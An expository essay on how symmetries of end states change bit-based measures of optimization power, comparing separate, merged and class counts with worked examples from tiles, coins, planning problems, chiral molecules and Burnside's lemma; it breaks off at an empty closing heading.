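# How symmetry changes measures of optimization power

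## Optimization power as target size, and where symmetry enters

Optimization power measures how strongly a process has steered a system, based on the size of the target the process hit. It is usually given in bits, and each additional bit means the target is half as large relative to everything that could have happened. Symmetry complicates the measure because many systems have end states that are rotated, reflected or relabeled copies of one another, and the score depends on whether the target contains one copy or all of them.

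Suppose a square tile over a square hole can sit at any of 360 orientations, one degree apart, all equally likely if nobody aims it. Someone turns the tile to 0 degrees and it drops in. If the target is that particular orientation, one state in 360 counts as success, and the optimization power is log₂ 360 = 8.49 bits. But the tile also fits at 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If the target is any orientation that fits, four states in 360 count, or one in 90, and the optimization power is log₂ 90 = 6.49 bits. The two scores for the same turn differ by log₂ 4 = 2 bits, the information needed to specify which of the four fits occurred. If the tile has a picture painted on it, the larger score is the right one, because three of the four fits leave the picture sideways or upside down.

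### Yudkowsky's measure

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, set out the calculation behind these figures. It needs a preference ordering over outcomes and a measure of the space of outcomes, which for a finite space can be a simple count. One takes the outcome achieved, counts every state that ranks equal to it or higher, divides by the size of the whole space, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the reciprocal. In the vocabulary used from here on, the state space is the set of all configurations the system could be in, the target set holds the states that count as success, and the baseline distribution gives the probability of each state if no optimization took place. Then:

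bits of optimization = −log₂ (baseline probability of the target set)

The probability inside the logarithm is the chance that a random draw from the baseline does at least as well as the optimizer. If one random draw in a million would do at least as well, the optimizer's result scores about 20 bits.

The target set includes outcomes ranked equal to the one achieved. Someone who only wants the hole filled ranks the four fitting orientations equally, so all four count and the formula gives 6.49 bits. It gives 8.49 bits if the ordering puts 0 degrees above the other three. The definition therefore gives either figure, depending on the ordering, though Yudkowsky does not discuss symmetric outcomes. He does separate the variables that affect a preference ordering from the residual ones that don't. For the owner of a plain tile, the extra two bits lie entirely in a residual variable.

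A commenter named Toby raised a small case of the same kind under Yudkowsky's *Economic definition of intelligence* (2008): printing ten million bits so that no two neighbors differ. Two strings succeed, all ones and all zeros, and flipping every bit turns either into the other. Toby scored the task at 9,999,999 bits, which counts both strings as part of the target. A target of one particular string would score 10,000,000. Yudkowsky's reply discussed the task's difficulty but not the figure. Another commenter asked how to choose a measure when real solutions are not discrete and cannot simply be counted.

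Yudkowsky also treats the score as evidence, a measure of how surprising the outcome would be without an optimizer. One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this repeats a familiar fault of p-values, and that one should instead compare the probability of the exact outcome with an optimizer present to its probability without one. For the tile, the result of this comparison depends on whether the machine favors one of the four orientations that fit. If the machine always leaves the tile at 0 degrees, finding it there is 360 times likelier with the machine than without it, which is 8.49 bits of evidence. If the machine leaves the tile in each of the four fits equally often, the probabilities are 1/4 and 1/360, a ratio of 90, which is 6.49 bits.

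*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) describes general counterparts of both kinds of machine. Its Boltzmann optimizer leaves an initial distribution unchanged at zero optimizing power and moves probability toward higher-valued states as power grows. Another optimizer in the paper puts all probability on a single best state at once. On a plain tile, the probability the Boltzmann optimizer puts on each fit would approach a quarter, because its weights depend only on a state's value and starting probability. Both optimizers end with the same expected value.

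### The baseline distribution

An ordering alone cannot supply a number. Dovetail's *Order-theoretic optimization*, from a research group that works on the theory of agents, notes that an ordering can show whether a trajectory is going up, but that comparing the strength of two trajectories typically takes more structure, such as a probability measure or a utility function. (Dovetail's own terminology differs on one point: Dovetail's *Optimization* reserves "optimization power" for optimization per unit time, as power in physics is energy per unit time. Yudkowsky's quantity is a total, however long the process took.)

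*Draft: Introduction to optimization* (Altair, 2023) makes that extra structure explicit. It starts from a probability distribution over states and an ordering that can compare any two states and allows ties. It defines the "absolute optimization" of a state as −log₂ of the total probability of all states that rank at least as high. This is Yudkowsky's quantity with the baseline specified. With eight equally likely states in a strict order, the best scores 3 bits, the second best 2, the fourth best 1, and the worst 0, since every state ranks at least as high as the worst.

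Altair then considers ties. If three coins are tossed and the results are ranked by the number of heads, the eight sequences fall into four classes: one sequence with no heads, three with one head, three with two heads and one with three. Each sequence still has probability 1/8, so the class with two heads has probability 3/8. Three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1, because four of the eight sequences do at least as well. Reordering the coins can turn any sequence into any other with the same number of heads, so these classes are also symmetry classes, although Altair does not describe them that way.

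Altair says that the baseline is a choice. Someone who knows nothing about the system can treat all states as equally likely, while someone who knows more can use the most spread-out distribution consistent with that knowledge. For a rocket meant to carry samples back to Earth, one might spread probability over all the space between the planets, only over the outcomes that release the fuel's known energy, or only over orbits that pass through the launch point. Success becomes less surprising as one assumes more. For the tile, suppose that it arrives down a square chute that already lines its edges up with the hole, so that only the four fitting orientations can occur, each with probability 1/4. Dropping the tile in then counts for 0 bits, because the chute guarantees the fit, but getting the picture upright still counts for 2 bits, because the chute doesn't favor any of the four orientations.

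### Flint's optimizing systems

Unlike the previous two definitions, the one in *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) depends on what would have happened if someone had bumped the tile halfway. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any state in a broad set, the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even when something disturbs it on the way. In dynamical systems theory, such a target set is called an attractor. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system, but billiard balls on a table are not, because moving one of them changes where the rest stop.

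Flint's definition adds robustness. Flint says that Yudkowsky looks at how improbable the final configuration is, whereas Flint looks at whether the system still gets there after a perturbation. A person who happens to drop the tile into place on the first try and a shaking tray that works it back in after every knock can both score 6.49 bits, but only the tray is robust. Flint suggests asking along how many dimensions a system can be disturbed, how large a disturbance it absorbs, whether it divides into a part that optimizes and a part that is acted on, and whether a tiny change could give it a different target. The definition describes what kind of thing a target is, but Flint gives no rule for combining the answers into a single score and no threshold for how much smaller than the basin the target has to be. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* reports that no formal definition of an optimizing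 system is currently accepted.

Flint's first worked example already contains a symmetry. A short program computes the square root of two by starting from a guess x and repeatedly stepping downhill on the function (x² − 2)². Flint notes that the program still converges if someone overwrites the guess while it runs, and lists a single target configuration, the square root of two. But the function has the same value at x and −x, so it has a second minimum at −√2, and changing the guess to −1 makes the program settle at about −1.414. Either the target set has two members, or the basin of attraction has to exclude negative guesses. Flint's wording allows the two-member reading, because a target set may have many members and a disturbance may change which of them the system reaches, as with a ball in a valley that has several low points.

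### The symmetries of the tile

Counting symmetric copies requires the idea of a symmetry group, which is a set of reversible transformations that leave the relevant structure unchanged, closed under combination and reversal. The turns of the plain tile by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form such a group, because any two in succession amount to a turn on the list, and each can be undone by a turn on the list. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 17*, a set of algebra notes, gives two conditions for a group to act on a set of states. The transformation that does nothing must leave every state unchanged, and applying two transformations one after the other must have the same effect as applying their combination.

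The orbit of a state is the set of states the group can turn it into. A tile at 10 degrees has the orbit 10, 100, 190 and 280. Because every transformation can be reversed, two orbits that share a state are the same orbit, so the orbits divide the state space without overlap. Here they divide 360 orientations into 90 orbits of four. Treating each orbit as a single point gives the quotient space, which for the tile has 90 points, one for each whole degree from 0 to 89.

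Some transformations may leave a state exactly as it is, and these form its stabilizer. The size of the orbit follows from it:

orbit size = group size / stabilizer size

The formula holds because two transformations send a state to the same place exactly when they differ by a member of its stabilizer. The group therefore splits into equal batches, each as large as the stabilizer, with one batch for every state in the orbit. A quarter turn always changes the tile's angle, so the stabilizer of any orientation contains only the turn by 0 degrees, and the orbit has 4/1 = 4 members. Stabilizers can be larger when the group includes reflections. Conrad's *Group Actions* lists all eight symmetries of a square with numbered corners, four turns and four reflections. One of the reflections swaps corners 2 and 4 and leaves corner 1 in place. The stabilizer of corner 1 contains that reflection and the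 turn by 0 degrees, so its orbit has 8/2 = 4 members, which are all the corners.

Reflections also act on the tile's orientation. If 10 degrees too far clockwise counts as the same miss as 10 degrees too far counterclockwise, the relevant group is the group of eight. The tile at 10 degrees then has an orbit of eight: 10, 80, 100, 170, 190, 260, 280 and 350. A tile that fits, or one turned by 45 degrees, still has an orbit of four, because reflecting it adds no new orientations. The 360 orientations therefore form 46 orbits, two of size four and 44 of size eight.

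### Two choices in the word "merge"

The nearest published treatment of the tile is Chirikjian's (2022) *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, which studies robots that assemble copies of themselves from loose parts. It measures the difficulty of assembly by the difference in entropy, or disorder, between the loose parts and the assembled ones. A part with symmetry has more correct placements. A cube, for example, has 24 correct orientations, while a part with no symmetry has one, so by the same arithmetic the cube needs log₂ 24 = 4.58 fewer bits. Chirikjian treats symmetry either as multiplying the number of correct placements or as shrinking the space of motions that the assembler has to consider. The two descriptions agree for the tile under quarter turns, because four successes in 360 is the same fraction as one in 90.

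They can disagree when orbits differ in size, which makes talk of "merging" symmetric states ambiguous. One decision is which states belong to the target. A separate count includes only the particular end state and treats its symmetric copies as misses, which gives the tile 8.49 bits. This count needs a reason, fixed in advance, for singling out that state. Otherwise, a tile jammed at 17 degrees also scores 8.49 bits if someone declares afterwards that 17 degrees was the goal. According to Dovetail, a good definition has to deal with this kind of trivial choice of target.

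The other decision is how much weight to give each orbit after merging. In a merged count, each orbit keeps the total baseline probability of its states, as Altair's coin sequences do. A fitting tile then has probability 4/360 and scores 6.49 bits, whether or not the group includes reflections. In a class count, all orbits are equally likely, whatever their size. With quarter turns alone, this gives the same score, because the 90 orbits are all the same size. With reflections included, a fitting tile is one of 46 possibilities, and its score falls to log₂ 46 = 5.52 bits, although neither the tile nor the hole has changed.

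*Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026), an information-theoretic account of how language models search for solutions, leaves both decisions to the user. The candidate answers can be either the reachable end states or a finite quotient of them into "effective solution classes". A fixed tie-breaking rule then selects one of the best candidates as the optimum. For the plain tile under quarter turns, the optimum is one answer out of 360 or one out of 90, depending on which set of candidates the user chooses.

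## Deciding which end states are equivalent

The tile's symmetry group is obvious because the hole is square. Few systems are this clear, and a badly chosen group can reduce any score to 0 bits. If the group can turn every state into every other, the whole state space is one orbit. Counting all copies of the outcome as success then gives the target probability 1, whatever the outcome was.

Four conditions keep a group from merging states that should stay apart. Most of them come from physics and automated planning, but combining them into a checklist for optimization power is a derivation, not a published result. With x for a state and g for any transformation in the proposed group, they are:

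- Dynamics: letting the system run and then applying g gives the same state as applying g first and then letting it run.
- Ranking: x and gx rank equally.
- Baseline: x and gx have the same baseline probability.
- Interaction: whatever later acts on the system, or responds to it, treats x and gx alike.

### Dynamics

Physicists usually apply the dynamics condition to whole histories. Giulini (2026), in *The Meaning and Facets of Symmetry in Physics*, counts a group as a symmetry of a law of motion if its transformations turn every solution of the law into a solution. Shifts, rotations and mirror images are symmetries of Newtonian gravity, but enlargement alone is not. If all distances grow by a factor of c, accelerations also grow by c, while the gravitational pull weakens by a factor of c². Stretching time by a factor of c^(3/2) makes the accelerations match the pull again, so a planetary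 system four times as large still obeys Newton's law if everything in it takes eight times as long.

The enlarged planets meet Giulini's condition but not the stricter one in the list. Their positions after one year don't match an enlarged copy of the original planets' positions after one year. Giulini's condition is enough if the system only has to reach the target eventually, but not if it has to be there at a fixed time.

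On its own, the looser condition also excludes very little. In *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time*, a philosophy of physics thesis, Gryb (2025) calls any transformation that turns solutions into solutions a "broad symmetry", and points out that for any two solutions of a theory, some broad symmetry turns one into the other. If no forces act on a particle, a shift in position and a change of velocity are enough to do this.

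A plausible exchange can fail, as in a small delivery problem from *Symmetry Reduction*, lecture notes from Saarland University (Torralba and Croitoru, 2018). The problem has one package, two trucks (A and B) and two places (L and R). Three letters give the locations of the package, truck A and truck B, in that order. The package can be at either place or in either truck, and each truck can be at either place, so there are 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. In state ARL, the package is in truck A at R, so unloading it gives RRL. If we change only the first letter, from A to B, the package is in truck B at L, and unloading it gives LRL. Merging ARL with BRL would therefore create an orbit from which unloading leads to no definite next orbit.

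Exchanging the trucks completely, both cargo and positions, preserves every possible move, and so does exchanging the two places. The two exchanges generate a group of four transformations, which divides the 16 states into five orbits, two with two states each and three with four.

Yudkowsky's score for a given outcome does not change when the dynamics condition fails, because it counts outcomes without regard to how the system moves. The failure matters for Flint's basins of attraction and for any baseline computed by running the system.

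### Ranking

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. It can save a lot of work by examining only one state from each orbit. Torralba and Croitoru give the example of a robot that carries balls from one room to another. Even if the planner can estimate the number of remaining steps to within one, a standard search has to examine at least 125 states for four balls and 5,046,269 for 16, largely because the balls are interchangeable.

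But the planner must not merge states that differ in how close they are to the goal. Suppose the goal in the truck example is to get the package to R. Exchanging the two places puts LLL and RRR in the same orbit, although RRR meets the goal and LLL is three actions away from it (load, drive, unload). A planner that discarded RRR as a copy of LLL would lose a state that already meets the goal. Torralba and Croitoru therefore keep only transformations that map goal states to goal states. They prove that symmetric states are then equally far from the goal, because any plan that works from one state can be transformed into a plan of the same cost that works from the other.

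For a package bound for R, this rules out exchanging the places but still allows exchanging the trucks. The group shrinks from four transformations to two, and the number of orbits rises from five to ten. Four of the 16 states have the package at R, so if all states are equally likely, delivery scores 2 bits. Treating the two places as equivalent would put eight states in the target, which would cut the score to 1 bit and count a package that never left L as delivered.

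Sometimes the goal itself is symmetric. In another example from the lecture notes, a player throws three darts and succeeds if all three hit the same one of two targets. Exchanging the targets is legitimate because either one will do, but it would not be if the rules specified the left target. Together, exchanges of the targets and of the darts reduce 15 states to four orbits, one for each number of throws remaining.

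Planning only requires distinguishing goal states from non-goal states. Similarly, for a single optimization score, the group only has to map the target set to itself. If the same group is used to score every possible outcome, it has to preserve every level of the ranking.

### Baseline

Planners can ignore the initial state when deciding which states are equivalent, but a measure of optimization usually cannot. *Enhanced Symmetry Breaking in Cost-Optimal Planning as Forward Search* (Domshlak, Katz and Shleyfman, 2012) gives the example of a truck that must bring two packages from different places to a third. Swapping the packages along with their starting places preserves the goal. It also preserves the initial state if the truck starts at the third place, but not if it starts beside one of the packages. An earlier method used only symmetries that preserved both the goal and the initial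 state. Domshlak and colleagues dropped the second requirement because symmetric states are equally far from the goal either way. In a search without estimates of distance, their planner solved 430 benchmark problems, compared with 421 for the earlier method and 392 without merging symmetric states.

In *Exploiting Symmetries by Planning for a Descriptive Quotient*, Abdulaziz, Norrish and Gretton keep the stricter rule that neither the initial state nor the goal may merge with anything else. Measuring optimization power often requires a similar rule. Suppose the baseline is what would happen if the truck drove around at random for a few minutes, picking up whatever it found. A truck that starts beside the first package is more likely to pick up that one than the other, so the two mirrored outcomes have different probabilities. If the dynamics condition holds, a symmetric start guarantees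 a symmetric baseline. Transforming the start transforms the whole distribution of later states in the same way, so if g leaves the start unchanged, it leaves that distribution unchanged too.

When the baseline condition fails, copies of the same outcome get different scores. Suppose the tile usually arrives with its picture upright, so that the upright fit (0 degrees) has a baseline probability of 1/100 and each of the other three fits has 1/400. Counted separately, the upright fit scores 6.64 bits and each of the others 8.64. Merged, the four fits have a probability of 7/400 and score 5.84 bits. The merged score still means what it did before, but one can no longer find it by subtracting log₂ 4 from a separate score. The difference is 0.81 bits for the upright fit and 2.81 for the others.

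Gryb discusses a physical example that meets the looser dynamics condition but not this one. Enlarging a planetary system and slowing it down turns solutions into solutions, but it is incompatible with the Liouville measure, the standard way of assigning a volume to a set of physical states. For one planet around a fixed sun, making the orbit 4 times larger and the period 8 times longer halves the velocity. Along each of the three directions in space, the range of positions grows by a factor of 4 and the range of velocities shrinks by a factor of 2, so the volume of a set of states grows by a factor of 2³ = 8. A set of states and its enlarged copy are therefore 3 bits apart.

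### Interaction

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. In isolation, the two forms have the same bond lengths and energy, apart from a minute difference in energy that physicists expect from the weak nuclear force. Inside a body they can behave very differently, because the body's own molecules are handed too. For example, one form of carvone smells of spearmint and the other of caraway, because receptors in the nose respond differently to each.

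When a reaction makes carvone from ingredients with no handedness, and nothing else favors either form, each molecule is equally likely to be left- or right-handed. Making only the spearmint form therefore counts as one more bit of optimization per molecule than making carvone of either form. A chemist who only wants to know the energy of the bonds can ignore that bit, but a chewing gum manufacturer has to count it because the two forms taste different.

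*Why Gauge?* (Rovelli, 2013) explains how a system can have a symmetry on its own but lose it when it interacts with another system. For example, three spaceships in a line might be able to measure only their distances from one another. Moving all three by the same amount changes nothing they can detect, and two distances describe the fleet. A second fleet of four ships needs three distances. When the fleets meet, the seven ships need six distances, one more than the fleets needed separately, because the gap between the fleets must now be included. Moving one fleet alone changes this gap, but moving both by the same amount still changes nothing the ships can detect.

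Carvone follows the same pattern. Reflecting the molecule and the nose together would leave the smell unchanged, but reflecting only the molecule changes it. With many molecules, the number of bits a symmetry can remove from the score depends on whether the molecules interact. If ten molecules are far apart, reflecting any one of them is a symmetry, and getting all ten into the spearmint form takes 10 bits. If they are packed into a crystal, each affects its neighbors, so only reflecting all ten together is a symmetry. A crystal of ten spearmint molecules then has one mirror-image copy instead of 1,023, and counting that copy as a success lowers the score by 1 bit instead of 10.

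Nobody can list everything that will ever interact with a system, so in practice, checking this condition means naming the interactions that matter, such as someone smelling a substance or looking at the picture on the tile.

### When copies are the same state

Giulini separates symmetries that change the physical state from symmetries that change only its mathematical description. A quarter turn of the tile changes its state, even if nobody cares about the difference, while measuring its angle from east instead of north changes only the number written down. Whether to count states related by the first kind of symmetry as one depends on the purpose, but counting descriptions related by the second kind separately gives credit for a difference in labels.

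It can be hard to tell which kind a symmetry is. Gryb proposes a criterion based on the set of quantities that a theory uses to represent a system's relevant features. Their starting values must uniquely determine their later values, and nothing outside the set may affect how they change. The set must also be just large enough to represent all the relevant features. A transformation is then redundant, or in physicists' terms a gauge symmetry, if it changes the description without changing any of these quantities.

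Gryb applies the criterion to Galileo's thought experiment about a ship sailing smoothly past a shore. The transformation adds a constant velocity to the ship. An observer on the shore who wants to track the ship needs both its position and its velocity, so for that observer the transformation is not redundant. Inside a closed cabin, though, butterflies fly, fish swim and water drips in the same way at any steady speed. A description of the cabin therefore needs only the positions and velocities of things in it relative to one another. Adding a constant velocity to the ship changes none of these, so for this description the transformation is redundant.

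If someone opens a window in the cabin, the description has to include the ship's velocity again. The view of the shore has no noticeable effect on how anything in the cabin moves, but it lets passengers observe the ship's motion, which the reduced description leaves out.

Gryb does not discuss optimization power, so the following consequence is derived here. Suppose the ship can have any of 16 speeds, all equally likely, and the captain brings it to one particular speed. In a description from the shore, the captain has achieved 4 bits of optimization. In a description of the closed cabin, all 16 speeds are the same state, so the captain has achieved 0 bits.

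For the same reason, Gryb treats some changes of scale as real and others as redundant. In the solar system, the stars and the spinning Earth serve as outside rulers and clocks, so enlarging a planet's orbit and slowing its motion is a real change. Nothing outside the universe can serve as a ruler or clock, so Gryb concludes that the universe's overall size is redundant. Removing size from the description can reveal attractors in what remains.

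The equations alone therefore do not decide whether a symmetry is redundant. The answer also depends on what the description is for, and Gryb admits that unnecessary quantities are particularly difficult to spot. Rovelli would resist calling these quantities merely redundant, because they are the "handles" through which one system couples to another. The example of the ship's window partly reconciles the two views, since the ship's velocity is unnecessary while the cabin is closed but needed to connect the cabin to the shore when the window is open.

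### The perturbation test

All of this requires a fairly good description of the system. Without one, we can sometimes run an experiment instead, moving the system from one copy to another and seeing whether it returns.

The dynamics condition predicts what happens when a settled system is transformed. Suppose the system has settled at a state A, so running it leaves it at A. If the condition holds, transforming A and then running the system gives the same state as running it from A and then transforming the result. That state is gA, so gA is also a resting state. A system that goes back to A therefore lacks the symmetry. For example, suppose someone gives a fitted tile a quarter turn and its owner turns it back to set the picture upright. The tile and the hole may have the symmetry, but the system of tile, hole and owner does not, and its only target is the upright fit.

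Staying put is consistent with a target that includes both copies, because Flint's definition allows a disturbance to change which member of the target set the system reaches. One example in *The ground of optimization* is a growing tree. If someone cuts off some of its branches, it still reaches full size, but in a different shape.

However, staying put is weaker evidence than returning, because the process may have stopped. Flint's square-root program quits once the slope of its function falls below 10⁻⁸, and if someone then changes the guess to 17, it stays at 17. A fair test therefore also moves the system to a state that is not a copy, as a control, and checks that it still reaches the target. A system can also stay put because it is biased toward one copy but unable to reach it, like a ball stuck in the shallower of two hollows. Shaking the ball many times and recording how often it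 ends up in each hollow would reveal the bias.

Even a perfect result applies only to the system that someone perturbed. For example, neither mirror-image form of carvone turns into the other on its own in a flask, but people can tell the two apart by smell.

### Ties and near-ties

If the ranking condition holds, Yudkowsky's definition needs no extra rule for merging equivalent states. Its target includes ties and therefore consists of whole orbits, so merging the states in each orbit does not change the score. A symmetry group is still useful for finding the ties and explaining why they exist.

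Ties can also arise without any symmetry. *Preliminary Thoughts on Quantifying Optimisation* groups configurations only by their value on the objective. A lump of putty and the tile therefore belong in the same group if they fill the hole equally well, although no rotation turns one into the other.

A ranking with no ties causes the reverse problem. Dovetail introduces orderings in which one of any two different states is always greater. Under such an ordering, every transformation that moves a state violates the ranking condition. If someone ranks the tile's four fits without ties, and above all other orientations, the fits score 8.49, 7.49, 6.91 and 6.49 bits, from best to worst, even if the reasons for preferring one fit to another are trivial.

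This sensitivity can be much larger. Suppose that 1,024 states tie for first place among 2²⁰ (about a million) equally likely states. Reaching any of the tied states scores 10 bits. If someone then comes to prefer one of them even slightly, reaching that one scores 20 bits. The extra 10 bits are log₂ 1,024, however weak the preference is. *Optimisation Measures* (2023) proves more generally that Yudkowsky's score is not continuous, meaning that an arbitrarily small change in utility (a number for how good an outcome is) can make the score jump. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) describes a similar problem with the second best of three outcomes. If all three are equally likely, it scores log₂ (3/2) = 0.58 bits whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst.

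The jump's effect on the average score depends on the process. A process that lands on each of the 1,024 states equally often hits the preferred one once in 1,024 tries, so its average score rises by 10/1,024, or about 0.01 bits. A process that always lands on the preferred state gains the full 10 bits, but it was already singling out one state in 1,024 before anyone cared which, so the bits do describe its behavior. A comment under *Optimisation Measures* suggests a similar defense, that optimization power should reflect how difficult an outcome is to achieve, not how desirable it is. This seems right for a measure of selection, but it does little to help someone who wants the score to indicate how much the outcome improved.

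One reply is to treat states as tied if their utilities differ by no more than some tolerance. Preferences smaller than the tolerance then add nothing, but a preference just above it still adds 10 bits. This rule also fails to sort states into groups. With a tolerance of 1, utilities of 0 and 0.6 count as tied, and so do 0.6 and 1.2, but 0 and 1.2 do not. Rounding utilities to fixed steps does produce groups, but it separates states that fall just on either side of a rounding boundary. The tolerance also has to change with the scale, because multiplying all utilities by ten represents the same preferences.

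Treating a range of end states as equivalent is easier to justify if the system itself determines the range. Flint's program stops when the slope falls below 10⁻⁸. Near the square root of two, the slope changes by about 16 for each unit change in the guess, so the program stops at any guess within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the exact root. Its stopping rule doesn't distinguish between these guesses, so a ranking that places some above others overstates the program's precision.

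The other reply is to include utilities in the measure. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries replacing the target's share of probability with its share of expected utility, measured from the worst possible outcome. The jump remains, because each of the 1,024 nearly equal states contributes about 1/1,024 of the group's utility, so narrowing the target to one of them still adds about 10 bits. The score also depends on how bad the worst outcome is, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

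*Optimisation Measures* shows why a better formula is hard to find. It requires a score to be continuous, to ignore the arbitrary scale and zero point of utility, to be zero when expected utility does not change, to rise whenever expected utility rises, and to be an average over individual outcomes. Only versions of expected utility with a chosen scale and zero point meet all these requirements. In such a score, a tiny preference has a tiny effect, but the score no longer measures the size of the target.

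The same work presents a proposal by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant that drops the averaging over outcomes. It measures the smallest change to the baseline distribution that would produce an expected utility at least as high as the one achieved. The size of a change from the baseline p to a new distribution p′ is the sum of p log₂ (p/p′) over all states.

Applying this to the tile shows what it gains and loses. Suppose a machine makes the tile fit 999 times in 1,000, and a fit has utility 1 and a miss 0. The smallest sufficient disturbance raises the total probability of a fit from 1/90 to 0.999, shared equally among the four orientations. Its size is

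(1/90) log₂ ((1/90)/0.999) + (89/90) log₂ ((89/90)/0.001) = 9.77 bits.

If the machine always chooses 0 degrees when it succeeds, and the fit at 0 degrees becomes better than the others by a millionth, the score rises by at most about 0.001 bits instead of jumping. If only 0 degrees counts as a success, 1/360 replaces 1/90 and the score is 9.91 bits. Narrowing the target from four orientations to one now adds 0.14 bits instead of 2, because the score depends mostly on how rarely the machine fails. A machine that never failed would have an infinite score in both cases.

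## Counting symmetric states separately, merged, or by class

Once a symmetry group passes these checks, the three counts require only arithmetic. The formulas below are derived from Yudkowsky's definition and are not a published result. Let X be a finite state space whose states are all equally likely under the baseline, G the symmetry group and T the target set. GT is the set of all states that transformations in G can produce from states in T, including T itself. Vertical bars give the number of members in a set, so |X| is the number of states.

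- separate count = log₂ (|X| / |T|)
- merged count = log₂ (|X| / |GT|)
- class count = log₂ (number of orbits in X / number of orbits in GT)

Under a uniform baseline, the probability of a set is its share of the states. The separate count is therefore −log₂ of the probability of T, and the merged count is −log₂ of the probability of GT. The class count is the same formula applied to the quotient space, with every orbit equally likely.

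### How many bits merging removes

Subtracting the merged count from the separate count cancels |X|:

separate − merged = log₂ (|GT| / |T|)

If the target T is a single state, GT is that state's orbit, so merging lowers the score by log₂ of the orbit size. Merging changes nothing if T already contains every symmetric copy of its states, because GT then equals T.

Other targets can lose an intermediate amount. Suppose the tile's target is 0 or 90 degrees, which is two of the four fits. Under quarter turns, GT has four members, so merging removes log₂ (4/2) = 1 bit. If the target is 0 or 10 degrees, GT has eight members and merging removes 2 bits. No target can lose more than log₂ |G| bits, because a state has at most |G| copies, including itself. (This limit is only useful for finite groups. A disc that can turn by any angle has infinitely many copies of each position.)

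For a single state, the result requires only that copies of the state have the same baseline probability, so the baseline as a whole needn't be uniform. If each of n copies has probability p, the merged probability is np, and −log₂(np) is smaller than −log₂ p by log₂ n. The class count doesn't use the baseline probabilities.

### Why the class count can be higher or lower

The difference between the merged and class counts comes from regrouping the same four numbers:

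merged − class = log₂ (|X| / |GT|) − log₂ (orbits in X / orbits in GT)

= log₂ [(|X| / orbits in X) / (|GT| / orbits in GT)]

= log₂ (mean orbit size in X / mean orbit size in GT)

If the target's orbits are smaller than average, the class count gives the target more probability than the merged count does, so its score is lower. If they are larger than average, its score is higher. The two counts agree if all orbits are the same size. For the tile with reflections included, the mean orbit size is 360/46 = 7.83 and the fits form an orbit of four. The difference is log₂ (7.83/4) = 0.97 bits, which is the gap between the earlier scores of 6.49 and 5.52.

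When the target is a single state, the separate count is log₂ |X| and the class count is log₂ of the number of orbits, no matter which state it is. Only the merged count depends on how symmetric the state is.

### Burnside's lemma

Listing the orbits one by one is impractical for a large state space, but Burnside's lemma gives their number without a list. In the form used by Feng (2025), in *The Dual Burnside Process*, a study of random sampling under symmetry, it is:

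number of orbits = (1 / |G|) × the sum, over every g in G, of the number of states that g leaves unchanged

The number of orbits is the average number of states that a transformation leaves unchanged. We can prove this by counting the pairs of a transformation g and a state x for which gx = x. Counting them by transformation gives the sum in the formula, and counting them by state gives the sum of the stabilizer sizes. Each state in an orbit of size n has a stabilizer of size |G|/n, so the n states of the orbit together contribute |G| pairs. The total is therefore |G| times the number of orbits, and dividing by |G| gives the lemma.

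Burnside's lemma confirms the tile's 46 orbits. Turning by 0 degrees leaves all 360 orientations unchanged, and the other three turns leave none. Each of the four reflections leaves two unchanged. For example, one keeps 0 and 180 degrees in place. The sum is 360 + 4 × 2 = 368, and dividing by the 8 symmetries gives 46.

Feng also counts the orbits for a relabeling symmetry, where someone sorts n items into three piles whose names don't matter. There are 3ⁿ labeled arrangements and six ways to permute the three names. Leaving the names alone preserves all 3ⁿ arrangements. Each of the three swaps of two names preserves only the arrangement with everything in the third pile. Rotating all three names preserves no arrangements. The number of orbits is therefore (3ⁿ + 3)/6.

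Ten items have 59,049 arrangements, which form 9,842 orbits. When copies are merged, putting all the items in one pile scores log₂(59,049/3) = 14.26 bits, because that arrangement has only three copies, one for each pile name. Any other division has six copies and scores 13.26 bits. When counted by class, both score 13.26 bits.

The pair-counting proof also gives another way to read the difference between the merged and class counts. The average stabilizer size over all states is |G| × (orbits in X) / |X|, so the mean orbit size is |G| divided by the average stabilizer size. The same holds within GT. Substituting both into the formula gives:

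merged − class = log₂ (average stabilizer size in GT / average stabilizer size in X)

The merged count is therefore the higher of the two when the end state is more symmetric than a typical state. In a large space where almost no state has any symmetry, the difference is very close to log₂ of the end state's stabilizer size.

### Three coins

With Altair's three coins, the class count can be higher or lower than the merged count. The group consists of the six ways to reorder the coins. Leaving the coins alone preserves all eight sequences, each of the three swaps preserves four, and each of the two rotations preserves two. The lemma gives (8 + 12 + 4)/6 = 4 orbits, one for each possible number of heads.

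| Target | Sequences in orbit | One named sequence | Merged | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heads | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Exactly one head | 3 | 3 | 1.42 | 2 |
| Exactly two heads | 3 | 3 | 1.42 | 2 |
| All heads | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The mean orbit size is 8/4 = 2. All heads is an orbit of one, so its merged count is higher than its class count by log₂ (2/1) = 1 bit. Exactly one head is an orbit of three, so its merged count is lower by log₂ (3/2) = 0.58 bits.

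Each of these targets is a single orbit. But Altair ranks sequences with more heads higher, so the target for one head also includes every sequence with two or three heads. This target contains seven of the eight sequences, or three of the four orbits, so one head scores 0.19 bits merged and 0.42 bits by class.

A footnote in Altair's *Draft* explains why the choice of variable doesn't affect the score. The score depends only on probability mass, which stays the same under any change of variable that preserves the ordering, such as stretching or shrinking the axis. Suppose a process produces a number x between 0 and 1, where higher is better and the baseline is uniform. Reaching 0.75 scores 2 bits, because a quarter of the probability lies at or above it. If someone records y = x² instead, the threshold becomes 0.5625. The probability moves with the states, so a quarter of it still lies at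 or above the threshold and the score is still 2 bits. But if they replace the original baseline with one that is uniform over y, 43.75% of the probability lies at or above the threshold, and the score falls to 1.19 bits.

Replacing the eight sequences with the four possible numbers of heads combines only sequences that tie, so the probability at or above each rank stays the same. The replacement is not reversible, so it is not quite a change of variable in Altair's sense. The merged count keeps the original probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8, while the class count gives each number of heads a probability of 1/4, much like spreading probability evenly over y.

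### The baseline behind the class count

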